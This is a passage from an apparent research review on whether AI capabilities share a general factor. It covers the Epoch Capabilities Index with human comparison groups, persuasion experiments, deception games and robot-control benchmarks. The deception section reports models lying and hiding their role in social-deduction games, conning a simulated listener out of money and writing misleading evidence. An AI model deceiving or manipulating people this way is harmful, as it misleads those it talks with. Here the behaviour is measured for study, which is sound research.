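The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab had this problem when it added human groups to the one-dimensional formula behind the ECI. It sorted published human scores by level of expertise. "Average humans" were mostly crowd workers, "skilled generalists" were mostly people who had or were studying for a degree and were tested outside their own field, and "domain experts" had usually trained in the subject of the test. When the Lab included all 38 benchmarks, average humans got a higher capability estimate than either of the other two groups.

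The formula rates a test as harder when test-takers do worse on it, and nearly all the test-takers are AI models. ARC-AGI, the original set of grid puzzles, counts as very difficult because models long did poorly on it, so the crowd workers who scored 77% on it receive a high ability estimate. Domain experts mostly took science exams such as GPQA Diamond, on which models do relatively well. Nobody had published average people's scores on those exams, which would have lowered the estimate for average people. When the lab filled in some of the missing scores with guesses, most of the expert groups again ranked above average humans, although the estimate for average humans was still too high.

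More data would not remove the problem entirely. In a one-dimensional formula, the test-taker with the higher capability should do better on every benchmark. Educated people working outside their field score about 22% on GPQA Diamond, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing, but graduates reach 98% on ARC-AGI. Many models show the opposite pattern, and a formula with a single number per test-taker cannot reproduce both.

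The lab's first solution was to drop eight of the 38 benchmarks, including ARC-AGI, the Visual Physics Comprehension Test and several tests of common sense. The human groups then ranked in the expected order, with average humans scoring 0.55, skilled generalists 1.54, domain experts 2.54 and top performers 4.53. GPT-5 scored 2.81. The lab openly stated its reason for dropping the tests and applied the ranking only to technical and scientific tests. This is still a very direct example of a single dimension that depends on the choice of tests, because the analysts removed the tests whose results contradicted it.

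### Four axes instead of one

The lab's later version restores the puzzles and gives each test-taker four abilities. Each benchmark has four positive loadings, which determine how much each ability counts towards its score. The predicted score is

g + (1 − g) / (1 + exp(−(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + a₃θ₃ + a₄θ₄ − d)))

where the θs are the abilities, the a's are the benchmark's loadings, d is its difficulty and g is the score from guessing. Because the abilities are added together, strength in one can make up for weakness in another. The lab also tried a version in which a benchmark requires all its abilities at once, but the fitting procedure did not settle on an answer.

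A crowd worker can now be high on the ability that ARC-AGI needs and low on the one that GPQA Diamond needs. The lab named the four axes after the benchmarks that depend most purely on each:

- Fluid Intelligence: ARC-AGI, ARC-AGI-2 and the Visual Physics Comprehension Test
- Scientific Knowledge and Reasoning: biology and chemistry questions from GPQA and from WMDP (a test of hazardous knowledge), and FrontierMath
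- Agentic Capabilities: long computer tasks such as SWE-Bench Pro and the Remote Labor Index
- Legacy QA: older question-and-answer tests such as OpenBookQA and BoolQ

The agentic axis recalls Burnham's second component, on which computer tasks also stood apart.

The lab compared versions by estimating how well each would predict scores left out of the fitting. The measure is the sum of the log probabilities that a version assigns to those scores, so higher is better. All the versions below used the full set of benchmarks.

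| Version | Predictive score relative to the final version | Different sets of axes found in repeated runs |
|---|---|---|
| One axis | −1,000 | 1 |
| Three axes, both assumptions | −191 | 2 |
| Four axes, no added assumptions | −107 | 2 |
| Four axes, human ordering only | −109 | 2 |
| Four axes, both assumptions | 0 | 1 |

The gain of 1,000 over one axis has a standard error of only about 33. Most of the gain comes from the extra axes, since four axes without any added assumptions come within 107 of the final version. The evidence that one axis is too few for this table is therefore much stronger than the evidence that these four are the right ones.

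The test may favor the more flexible versions, though, because the lab treats each reasoning setting of a model as a separate test-taker. When a score is left out, the table often still contains scores from the same model at other settings. Predicting how a model does at high effort from its profile at medium effort is easier than predicting scores on a new kind of benchmark, and a version that can store a detailed profile has an advantage at it.

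### How adding people changes the number of dimensions

Adding a new kind of test-taker can create a dimension even if one general factor would be enough for each kind separately. The four-axis result therefore doesn't show that AI models by themselves need four dimensions.

Suppose scores on puzzles and science correlate 0.8 among models and also 0.8 among people, with a variance of 1 within each group. Suppose also that people average one unit above the overall mean on puzzles and one unit below it on science, and that models do the reverse. In a pooled sample with equal numbers of both, each test has a variance of 2, because the gap between the groups adds 1. The covariance is 0.8 within the groups minus 1 between them, or −0.2, so the pooled correlation is −0.1. Anyone who analysed only the pooled data would conclude that puzzle and science scores are almost unrelated.

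The real table has far fewer human groups than models. The nine groups supply about 50 scores in total, which is probably too few to produce the whole gain directly. They may contribute indirectly, because a human score that contradicts the single axis makes the formula treat that benchmark as noisier for all test-takers. Running the comparison on AI models alone would show how much of the gain depends on the human scores, but the lab did not report that result.

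On these tests, abilities go together in different combinations in people and models because the two learn in such different ways. Most people can easily follow a ball in a picture or spot a symmetry, but learning the chemistry in WMDP takes years, and a chemist usually learns little biology at that level. A language model has read about both subjects. On WMDP's chemistry questions, experts in the field scored 43% and the best model scored 81%. The lab says that the science axis reflects breadth of recall more than the ability to do research.

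### What the assumptions contribute

Only 6% of the four-axis table is filled in, or about six scores per test-taker, which is not much for estimating four abilities each. Without added assumptions, the fitting procedure found two different sets of axes that explained the scores about equally well, and repeated runs agreed only after the lab added two assumptions. One is that each new release in a model family tends to improve on the last, whereas Epoch AI's one-dimensional index assumes nothing about release dates or developers. The data can override the lab's assumption, but estimates for recent models with few scores may depend heavily on it.

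The other assumption strictly requires domain experts to be at least as good as skilled generalists on every axis, and a committee to be at least as good as its members. This is reasonable, but it means we can't use the analysis to test whether human abilities are correlated. The human groups are also composites. "Average human" stands for crowd workers on one test and three volunteers on another. No individual took the whole battery, so there are no correlations between people's scores to analyse. In the Minnesota study, by contrast, the same adults took all 42 tests.

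Even with both assumptions, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently while explaining the scores just as well. In those four runs, the human groups were on average 2.71 units lower on the agentic axis and 0.71 higher on the fluid axis. The agentic shift is large, given that the lab treats an ability as well estimated when its standard deviation is below 0.33. In the other six runs, the best models in late August 2026 were probably above average humans on fluid intelligence and had about reached skilled generalists on agentic tasks. In the four differing runs, the models were still below average humans on fluid intelligence and close to passing every human group on agentic tasks. On the science axis, the groups moved by only 0.04, and the best models were probably ahead of all of them.

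The Legacy QA axis may reflect the age of the tests and models more than any ability. The eight benchmarks that define it most purely have no scores from models released after mid-2024. Recent models can be placed on it only by relying on the assumption about model families, so the lab leaves the axis out of its forecasts. Old tests taken only by old models will tend to group together whatever they measure. Running these eight on a few current models would show whether the axis reflects anything besides age.

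If we set this axis aside, the split between puzzles, science and agentic work is plausible because it follows differences in what the tests require. But it doesn't rule out a general factor among models. The lab's forecasts show the best models improving on all three axes, and models that are strong on one are often strong on the others. Four correlated abilities can have a general factor above them, as with Burnell's three.

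*Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions*, also from the lab, has fewer gaps and uses the ADeLe ratings for 21 models that all answered the same questions. For a human comparison, it estimates the abilities of typical and strong students aged 13 to 14 from international success rates on 183 school test questions. The best models passed the strong students in 2023 or 2024 on all seven groups of dimensions where a comparison was possible, and they have kept improving on all 18 dimensions. This fits a broad general factor, but Burnham's contingent explanation also predicts that abilities would rise together over time.

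One of the 18 dimensions is spatial and physical reasoning. In a medium-difficulty task on that scale, the model pictures where a thrown ball will land in a light wind and answers in writing. Coloured grids, pictures of boxes and long software projects widen the range of tests considerably, but a model still completes all of them on a computer. The people in these comparisons mostly took the same tests as the models, so their scores can't be used to tell how much better or worse they would be at catching the ball.

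## Persuasion and the detection of deception

Persuasion and lying can happen entirely in text, so language models can be tested on both without special equipment. Researchers still rarely include such tests in the batteries they use to derive a general factor, partly because neither skill can be scored against an answer key. A model succeeds only if it changes somebody's mind or gets somebody to believe a lie, so every score also depends on the other party.

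### How researchers measure persuasion

Most large experiments use the same design. People rate their agreement with a statement about, say, housing policy on a scale from 0 to 100. A computer then randomly assigns them to talk with a model that argues for the statement or to a control group that has no persuasive conversation. Afterwards everyone rates the statement again. The persuasive effect is the average final rating in the first group minus the average in the control group, so averages of 60 and 50 give an effect of 10 percentage points. Because assignment is random, the groups differ beforehand only by chance, and analysts can use the first rating to correct for some of that difference.

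*Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2024) used an early, simpler version of this design to compare messages from 24 models. The 25,982 participants, all American adults, gave only a final rating, and those outside the control group first read one message of 150 to 250 words. A tenfold increase in parameters was associated with a gain of about 2.9 points. But larger models had no reliable advantage once the researchers adjusted for whether a message was coherent, on topic and on the assigned side. The best models already had perfect scores on that measure. A test like this separates weak models from strong ones but hardly separates the strong ones from each other, so its loading on a general factor would probably be high in a sample with many weak models and low in a sample of recent ones.

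### Scale, post-training and prompting

Conversations persuade people more than single messages do, and they allow for larger differences between models. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 models talk with 76,977 British adults about 707 political issues. They wanted to separate the effects of a model's scale (how much computation went into its initial training), its post-training (the further training that turns a text predictor into a usable assistant), and its instructions for the conversation.

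| Change | Effect on persuasion (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Ten times the training computation, all models | +1.59 |
| The same, only models with identical post-training | +1.83 |
| The same, only models with their developers' own post-training | +0.32 (not distinguishable from zero) |
| A newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one | +3.50 |
| Choosing replies for persuasiveness, openly available models | +2.32 |
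| Choosing replies for persuasiveness, developers' models | +0.63 |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence instead of a basic instruction | +2.29 |
| Giving the model information about the person | +0.43 |

The researchers trained a second model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how far each reply would shift a listener. The persuading model wrote at least twelve replies at every turn, and the system sent the one predicted to shift the listener most. This raised a small Llama model's persuasive effect from about 6 points to about 9, roughly the level of the older GPT-4o. Training models to imitate 9,000 successful conversations made no significant difference.

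The result for models with identical post-training favours a broad general factor. Persuasion rose with scale among these models, and Ruan and colleagues found that scores on ordinary benchmarks also rise with scale within model families. The flat result for developers' own models does not clearly count against a broad factor, because it relates persuasion to computation rather than to benchmark scores. Post-training can raise benchmark scores too, so the newer GPT-4o may have improved at persuasion and at other tasks together. The study's results do not include the correlation between persuasion and benchmark scores that would settle this.

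The small Llama model is better evidence that a model can become more persuasive without becoming more capable in general. Picking the most persuasive of twelve political replies is unlikely to make a model better at mathematics or coding. If developers or political campaigns tuned many models this way, and those models entered the sample, persuasion would load less on the general factor than it does among ordinary assistants.

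Comparisons between published experiments add little here. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found no significant difference between GPT-3, GPT-4 and Claude 3 models, but the three groups contained only five, four and three results, so the analysis could have missed quite a large difference.

### Models against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026; revised from a June preprint) uses 18,978 conversations to examine whether models persuade better than skilled people. The people being persuaded did not know whether their partner was a person or an AI model, and the control group chatted with a model about something unrelated to politics.

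| Human persuaders | Number | Effect compared with control | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching (43 returned) | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the ten issues, spent about eight paid hours preparing, and could win up to £1,000. Their coaching consisted of practising against the AI that had beaten them and seeing what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. The coaching improved their result by only 1.0 point, which was not statistically significant.

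In another experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children after a conversation. Claude Opus 4.6 raised donations by 21.3 pence on average compared with the control group, while canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the same charity raised them by 6.6 pence. Neither effect was detectable when participants made a new donation decision about four and a half months later. After five to ten months, the shift in political attitudes had also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 for AI and from 7.3 to 0.4 for human persuaders.

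### Why a high average does not give a loading

None of these leads over people shows how persuasion relates to other abilities. A test's loading on the general factor depends only on differences between models, because standardising the scores removes the test's average. If all six AI models in these experiments had shifted attitudes by 13 points, they would have beaten every group of people, but their scores could not have correlated with anything because they would not have varied. If the effects had ranged from 10 to 16 points, the correlation with a benchmark would have depended on which models had the larger effects. A skill at which every model is poor can also load highly if the strongest models overall are the least poor at it.

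Six models are also too few to estimate the correlation between persuasion and a benchmark precisely. If the correlation in the sample were 0.5, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.5 to 0.9.

AI's lead probably came from the speed and length of its replies. The models wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held the models to human speed and length, their lead over the coached debaters disappeared (0.0 points, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6). Even a weak language model writes much faster than a person, so speed could put all models ahead of people without separating strong models from weak ones, producing a high average without a high loading.

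How the models use that speed may depend more on general ability. Unconstrained models made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation, compared with about 12 for the slowed versions. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variance in persuasive effect. Producing many relevant claims about any subject takes broad knowledge, which exams such as MMLU also test. But exams give credit only for correct answers, and Hackenburg and colleagues found that accurate and inaccurate claims were associated with about equal amounts of persuasion. In the 2025 experiments, the newer GPT-4o was more persuasive than the older one, but the share of its claims that were accurate was about 12.5 percentage points lower. So there is reason to expect a correlation between persuasion in text and ordinary benchmark scores, but one well below 1.

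### Persuasion tests that follow general capability and tests that do not

Experiments with people are slow, so many researchers use another language model as the listener. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) reports that larger models such as DeepSeek-R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o shifted the opinions of a small Llama model more than other models did. This supports a link between persuasiveness and capability, although the listener was always the same model.

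Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026), in *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, measured the link directly. They adapted nine published tests to a common set-up and ran them on the same fifteen models, from Llama-3.2-3B to GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-4.1-mini played every listener and GPT-4o was the judge wherever a test needed one. No public leaderboard covered all fifteen models, so the researchers measured general capability themselves, by averaging results on MMLU-Pro and on IFEval, a test of following instructions. One persuasion test was too unreliable to analyse. The other eight gave these rank correlations with capability:

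| Test | What the model has to do | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Subjective Opinion | Win support for a claim on a social or political issue | 0.90 |
| Rationale | Justify a choice between two arguments better than GPT-4 did | 0.65 |
| Reduce Meat | Talk a simulated person into eating less meat | 0.63 |
| Rewrite Text | Make a text by a human writer more persuasive | 0.58 |
| MakeMeSay | Get the listener to say a secret word without noticing | 0.58 |
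| Benign Request | Talk a reluctant listener into a harmless request | 0.50 |
| MakeMePay | Play a con artist and obtain money | −0.04 |
| False Claim | Write misleading evidence for a wrong answer | −0.57 |

Subjective Opinion behaves like an ordinary benchmark. Its correlation of 0.90 is in the range of loadings that Zhu, Krakauer and others found for exams and coding tests, though with fifteen models the interval runs from about 0.7 to 0.97. Its ranking of the models was closer to the capability score's than to any other persuasion test's.

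Five of the tests involve honest persuasion: Subjective Opinion, Rationale, Reduce Meat, Rewrite Text and Benign Request. They correlate 0.56 with one another on average and 0.65 with capability. If a single persuasion factor explains the correlations among the five, each test loads about 0.75 on it (the square root of 0.56), and the factor correlates with capability at about 0.65/0.75, or 0.87. This is a rough estimate from a small sample, but it is almost the same as the 0.86 between categories of benchmark in Epoch AI's data, so by this measure honest persuasion of a language model is about as closely related to general capability as mathematics is to coding.

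The sample's wide range of ability accounts for much of this agreement. The smallest models ranked near the bottom on most of the tests. Across all eight tests, the average correlation between rankings was 0.35 for the ten models that the researchers ran on their own machines and 0.00 for the five frontier models. With only five models, the 0.00 is weak evidence of separate abilities, but it does mean that we can infer little from the high correlations about differences among the best models.

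### When a low score means a refusal

Scores on the three manipulative tests (MakeMeSay, MakeMePay and False Claim) were almost uncorrelated with one another (0.03 on average) and with scores on the honest tests (0.06). The stronger models often refused to take part, which was scored as zero persuasion, so these low correlations may not mean that manipulation is a separate ability, or several. Claude Fable 5.1 refused every game of MakeMeSay, and both it and GPT-OSS-120B refused nearly every game of MakeMePay.

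In False Claim, GPT-5.6 Sol rarely refused outright, but in 64% of its paragraphs it corrected the false claim instead of supporting it. Counting both refusals and corrections, models declined between 12% and 84% of the time, and more capable models declined more often (a correlation of 0.76). When Dementaviciute and colleagues scored only the paragraphs that argued as instructed, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded with 91% of them, compared with a median of 63%, and more capable models generally ranked higher. The correlation of −0.57 therefore seems to come from the models' willingness to argue for false claims rather than their ability to do so.

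Leaving out refusals can skew the score of a model that declines most requests, because the few it accepted may have been the easier or less harmful ones. Excluding direct refusals from all eight tests raised the average correlation between them only from 0.25 to 0.34, so much of the disagreement remained. Dementaviciute and colleagues cite a study by Zaman and colleagues that counted how often six models used manipulation in six settings. The models' rankings barely correlated between settings (0.055 on average).

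Developers could measure ability more accurately by testing a model before its final safety training. Outside researchers usually have only the released version, so they can't tell how much of a low score on manipulation is due to reluctance rather than inability.

### Producing deception and detecting it

A good liar may be poor at spotting lies, so tests of deception need to score lying and lie detection separately. Games such as Mafia and Werewolf allow this because a few players secretly belong to a hostile team and try to avoid discovery, while the others try to identify them through discussion and votes.

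O'Gara (2023) had GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 play *Hoodwinked*, a text game in which one player kills the others while they look for a way out of a house. The more advanced model was the better killer in 18 of 24 comparisons, compared with about 12 expected by chance. The improvement seemed to come from more persuasive discussion rather than different moves. This supports a link between capability and skill at deceiving, although three models from one company cannot show how strong the link is.

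*Among Us* (Golechha and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) tested 18 models in 2,054 games based on the video game of the same name. Each game had two impostors, who kill crew members and pretend to do tasks, and five crew members, who win by completing the tasks or voting out both impostors. The researchers gave each model two Elo ratings, one as an impostor and one as a crew member. Elo ratings have no fixed chance level. All models start at 1,500, a win raises the rating, and a lead of 100 points over the opponents corresponds to an expected win rate of 64%. In a single vote with all seven players alive, a crew member who accuses another player at random is right one time in three.

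Models with extensive training in step-by-step reasoning, such as DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had much higher deception ratings than the others, but their detection ratings were about the same as those of smaller and older models. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso conclude that advances in frontier models have improved deception more than detection. If so, the two skills would load quite differently on a general factor.

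The scoring could produce some of that difference. An impostor shares its result with one other model, while a crew member shares it with four. A good detector therefore has less influence on who wins, and detection ratings would lie closer together even if the models differed equally in both skills. The crew can also win by finishing its tasks without detecting anyone. The study's main results compare the two ratings with each other but give no correlation between either rating and standard benchmarks, and the positions of a few well-known models are not a substitute for that correlation.

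*Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) covers 1,100 rounds of the same game. Players deceived each other mostly with evasive or ambiguous statements, and deception rarely raised their chance of winning. An impostor's win rate may therefore reflect when and where it kills as much as how well it deceives. In *Lies We Can See* (2026), models play the game in a three-dimensional world, where they can also mislead others by how they move. The paper argues that earlier findings may partly reflect how researchers set up the players, for example what they let them see and do, and not just the underlying models.

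### A game that isolates detection

*Deceive, Detect, and Disclose* (Costa and Vicente, 2025) reduces Mafia to a single decision. Three players remain when discussion starts: a mafioso who wants to avoid arrest, a detective who knows who the mafioso is, and a villager who knows nothing and has to decide which of the other two to believe. Ten models played 14,000 games in various combinations of roles.

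The researchers predict the mafioso's chance of winning, p, with the formula

log(p / (1 − p)) = v × (m − d)

where m is the mafioso's skill at deceiving, d is the detective's skill at disclosing the truth, and v is the villager's sensitivity to the difference. This closely resembles an item response model. If the detective is one unit better than the mafioso, the mafioso wins 27% of games when v is 1 and 12% when v is 2. A villager with v at zero votes at random, and the mafioso wins half the time. The formula predicted results for combinations left out of the fitting with 77% less squared error than a constant guess of one half.

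As villagers, the models ranged from 85.7% accuracy for Grok 3 Mini to 50.6% for Claude Sonnet 4. Chance is 50%. People barely differ in how well they detect lies, but these models differed by up to 35 points, so a lie-detection test for models could in principle correlate strongly with other tests.

Costa and Vicente stress that larger models had no consistent advantage in the three roles, with Claude Sonnet 4 ranking below two small models from Meta and Mistral. That is surprising, but it doesn't estimate a loading on the general factor. Small models are not always weak on benchmarks, and a few unexpected places in a ranking of ten are compatible with many different correlations. The accuracy also depends on more than the ability to detect lies. Detectives did 7.1 points better when they spoke last, and in one example, Claude Sonnet 4 called the detective's certainty compelling and then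 voted to arrest the detective. A model might fail here because it reasons badly about the rules of the game.

### Judging human statements

In all these games, models judge other models. Lies told by people could be easier or harder to detect, and *Hidden in Plain Text* (2026) offers a partial comparison. GPT-4 Turbo read transcripts of Mafia games and guessed which players were mafia. It was less accurate when the players were language models than when they were people. The paper concludes that the models deceive better, but GPT-4 Turbo may also find it easier to spot signs of lying in people. Because the study used only one detector, it can't show whether better models are better detectors.

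*Tells of a Lying Machine* (2026) notes that a player's role does not show whether a particular statement is a lie, because a mafia member also says many true things. It mentions two 2024 studies that used human conversations. Yoo and Kim had language models identify the deceivers in Mafia games, and Hazra and Majumder studied a game show in which the truth is verifiable. The game show is better suited to a benchmark. Many models could judge the same statements, half of them true so that guessing would score 50%, and their scores could be included in a factor analysis like those from any other test.

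### The cost of a social battery

Persuasion benchmarks with human listeners are expensive. In the 2026 experiments, participants earned about £12 an hour and a typical conversation about politics lasted 14 minutes, so each conversation cost about £2.80 in pay. At 1,000 conversations per model, paying participants for their conversation time alone would cost about £270,000 for the 96 model configurations in Zhu's table. Samples of about that size gave margins of error of 1.4 to 2.1 points for the effects of the human groups. The four developers' models in the last of the 2025 experiments were only about three points apart from best to worst, so 1,000 conversations each would be enough to tell the best model from the worst, but not to tell apart models with adjacent ranks.

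Researchers can ethically ask a model to defraud GPT-4.1-mini but not an unsuspecting volunteer, so they can test the most harmful kinds of manipulation only on simulated listeners. The UK AI Security Institute, which supported the 2026 experiments, also does not allow the researchers to share most of the transcripts, partly because others could use them to train more persuasive models. The precaution is reasonable, but it makes it harder for other researchers to build a shared benchmark from the data.

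Scores also depend on the opponent. Dementaviciute and colleagues left out social-deduction games for this reason, and the Epoch Capabilities Index does not accommodate Elo ratings. Using one fixed listener makes scores comparable, but they still depend on which listener is used. When the researchers replaced GPT-4.1-mini with a Claude model in two tests, the new rankings correlated 0.77 and 0.83 with the old ones. In Reduce Meat, the ranking for an easily persuaded character correlated −0.30 with the ranking for a stubborn one, even though the same model played both.

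The last obstacle is that few models have scores on several social tests as well as the usual benchmarks. Only GPT-4o appeared in both the 2025 and the 2026 persuasion experiments, even though some of the same researchers ran both. An overlap of fifteen models on nine tests is large for this field, but with fifteen models, a correlation near zero has a standard error of about 0.27, so a true correlation of 0.2 between persuasion and general capability would be hard to distinguish from one of 0.6.

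## Physical manipulation

Any language model can take a persuasion test, though few have. Physical skill, by contrast, has been missing from test batteries because until 2026 the systems that controlled robots were mostly not the ones that answered exam questions. Many robot controllers are vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a short instruction into movements of an arm or hand. They usually contain a small language model, but researchers test them on robot tasks rather than science questions or coding.

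The robot controllers have scores only on robot tasks, and the general models have scores only on other tests. A correlation between two tests requires systems with scores on both, so robot tasks can't be correlated with the other tests. Epoch's method for sparse tables doesn't help either, because it relies on some models having scores on both kinds of test.

### Answering, planning and controlling

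Researchers use "physical" or "embodied" to describe three different skills. The first is answering questions about a physical scene, such as where a ball will land. The second is planning a robot's actions, such as which room to enter, while other software handles the movement. The third is controlling the movement itself by specifying the gripper's position, its angle and how far it opens.

The usual batteries test only whether models can answer questions about physical situations, with benchmarks such as PIQA and the Visual Physics Comprehension Test. *Embodied First Exam* (2026) lists several planning benchmarks set in simulated households, including ALFWorld and EmbodiedBench, but none of the factor analyses described so far included one.

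Models do not do equally well at all three. *Frontier LLMs Enter the World of Robotics* (2026) tested GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon on the same robot tasks. All four scored high on following instructions and lowest on general manipulation. As with persuasion, a test's average score does not show how strongly the test loads on the general factor.

### Planning without hands

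*Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) isolated planning by using a robot with no arms. The robot has a wheeled base, a camera and a laser scanner, and existing software steers it around obstacles. The model decides when to drive, turn, take a photo, go to a point on the map or send a message. The tasks are parts of one errand, delivering butter to someone in a building. Three people did the same tasks through a web interface, without knowing the layout.

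| Task | People | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini ER 1.5 | Claude Opus 4.1 | GPT-5 | Grok 4 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the delivered packages | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 60% | 20% | 0% |
| Work out which package holds the butter | 100% | 40% | 40% | 0% | 60% | 80% | 40% |
| Notice that the user has moved | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Wait until the user confirms the pick-up | 67% | 20% | 0% | 20% | 20% | 0% | 0% |
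| Plan a route in steps of at most 4 metres | 100% | 40% | 20% | 60% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Complete the whole delivery | 100% | 40% | 0% | 40% | 40% | 40% | 0% |
| Average | 95% | 40% | 27% | 37% | 30% | 23% | 7% |

The ranking matches general benchmarks only loosely. Llama 4 Maverick was the weakest of these models on most general benchmarks and came last here, but GPT-5, probably the strongest overall at the time, came third. Each model had only 30 runs, so Gemini 2.5 Pro's lead over GPT-5, twelve successes to nine, could easily be luck. Only Llama 4 Maverick, with two successes, is clearly behind the leaders. The tasks also don't obviously measure a single ability. Success rates for finding the packages and for identifying the right one correlate at about −0.55 across the six models, but this is also weak evidence because each model had only five runs per task.

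Google trained Gemini ER 1.5 specifically for reasoning about robots, and it did worse than Gemini 2.5 Pro. Sharrock and colleagues conclude that such training did not help. But they also note that Gemini ER 1.5's response times resemble those of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller model. If Google built it on Flash, the comparison with Pro is weak evidence about whether the training helped.

### Robot controllers on real hardware

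Tests of robot controllers also tend to cover few conditions, because a laboratory usually has one room and a fixed set of tasks. *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and Lee, 2025) spread the testing across seven academic institutions that all had the same type of robot. The evaluators compared two controllers at a time in varied settings instead of repeating a standard set of tasks. More than 600 of these paired trials produced a ranking of seven controllers, which the study found more accurate than rankings from conventional centralised tests.

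RoboArena is a good way to find out which robot controller is best, but it can't supply the data missing from the table. All seven systems it ranked were robot controllers, which have no science exam scores to compare with their ranks.

### General models at the controls

In 2026, researchers began letting general models control robot arms directly, so the same models can now take both physical tests and other benchmarks. *The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics* (Leet, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on one real two-armed robot. The six tasks included stacking bowls, putting a cap on a pen and storing objects in a safe. At each step, the model received images from three cameras and chose a target position for each gripper. It had 40 actions per attempt and got partial credit for each stage it completed. Each configuration made 120 attempts.

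Gemini 4 Argon had the best score, 48.4%, with Claude Opus 5.5 0.13 points behind. Among record-setting models released between July and October, scores doubled about every 54 days. This fits a broad general factor, since newer models also tend to do better on ordinary benchmarks. But Gemini 3.8 Flash, from Google's range of smaller and cheaper models, did much better than Claude Opus 5, which fits less well. Opus 5 found good positions for its gripper but took an average of 6.7 actions to find them. It would probably have scored higher with more than 40 actions, so the test partly measures how few actions a model needs.

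In *From Reasoning to Action*, Espinola, Zhang and Xiang (2026) tested six general models on ten simulated household tasks from the LIBERO-10 benchmark. Each model had 100 attempts at each of three levels of reasoning effort. At high effort, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 44% of attempts, Gemini 4 Argon in 43%, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol in 33% each, Claude Opus 5 in 6% and GPT-6 Luna in none. The order is similar to the one on the real robot, with Argon and Astra near the top and Opus 5 far behind.

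Models that do well on some LIBERO-10 tasks also tend to do well on others. Across the six models, total successes on the three basket tasks and on the two stove tasks have a correlation of about 0.92, or 0.84 without GPT-6 Luna. Two other tasks can't contribute to any correlation because no model completed them. This looks like a small positive manifold among physical tasks, though the tasks share a simulator and a control interface. The real-robot study used the same control software, so skill with that software could explain some of the agreement between the studies.

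Neither study correlates its results with a general index. The effect of reasoning effort is the nearest substitute, because it changes how much a model thinks without changing its training or release date. From low to high effort, Astra rose from 28% to 44% and Opus 5.5 from 9% to 33%, while Opus 5 fell from 10% to 6%. Extra reasoning usually helps with mathematics and coding, so at least one thing that raises ordinary benchmark scores also tends to raise physical manipulation scores.

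### Whether a stronger model makes a better controller

Another way to get shared test-takers is to build robot controllers from general models whose other scores are known. In *VLM4VLA*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this with nine vision-language models (language models that also accept images). They added less than 1% new parameters to each, trained all nine on the same robot data, and tested them in three simulators. Scores on questions about images correlated strongly with results in one simulator, Calvin, but showed no apparent relation to results in the other two, SimplerEnv and LIBERO. Zhang and colleagues conclude that general capability predicts robot control poorly.

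But in the published scores, the three simulators don't agree with one another either. Across the nine models, Calvin correlates at about −0.67 with SimplerEnv and −0.20 with LIBERO, and SimplerEnv correlates at 0.17 with LIBERO. A separate physical ability should produce clear positive correlations between physical tests, which these scores don't show. The models also scored close together in two of the simulators (within 16 points in SimplerEnv, where each had 96 trials), so noise and quirks of each simulator could determine much of their ranking.

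The same study found that general training is still necessary. Controllers trained from scratch, without a vision-language model, performed very poorly in Calvin and SimplerEnv. Vision was the weak point: performance fell sharply when the image-processing part of the model was kept from adapting to robot data, but freezing the word representations made little difference. One model's vision was frozen only during the final training. Earlier training to predict robot movements from real images, with its vision free to adapt, raised its success in SimplerEnv from 27.6% to 45.7%. Visual features that suffice for answering questions about a picture apparently leave out details needed to control a robot arm.

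Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ScaleVLA*, found a clearer benefit from a stronger model. They attached the same movement module to frozen models with 2 billion to 552 billion parameters and varied the number of human demonstrations per task.

| Demonstrations per task | LIBERO-Goal, 2B | LIBERO-Goal, 552B | LIBERO-Long, 2B | LIBERO-Long, 552B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 39.4% | 77.4% | 24.0% | 62.2% |
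| 10 | 55.0% | 87.8% | 56.0% | 75.0% |
| 25 | 85.2% | 97.6% | 69.6% | 84.6% |
| 50 | 85.6% | 95.4% | 82.4% | 86.8% |

The large model leads by 38 points on both sets of tasks with five demonstrations, and by 10 points on one set and 4 on the other with 50. General training seems to substitute for robot data, although the gap must also shrink as scores approach 100%. On kitchen tasks with more room for improvement, the 552-billion-parameter model's lead over the best smaller model grew from about five points to nine with more data.

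Size may not be the cause. On those kitchen tasks, models from 2 billion to 32 billion parameters all scored about the same, and only the largest model stood out. It comes from a different developer and receives more than twice as many input tokens per observation. When a real robot had to plug in a phone charger, the largest model succeeded in nine of ten attempts and the 2-billion-parameter model in four, but the difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06). A smaller model with extensive earlier training on robot data succeeded in eight. *GigaBrain-0.7* (2026) reports that larger models were not always better on real robots. Of the three candidates, only PaliGemma2 ever folded a shirt, while Gemma 4 did well on more structured tasks.

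### A separate ability or a shortage of data

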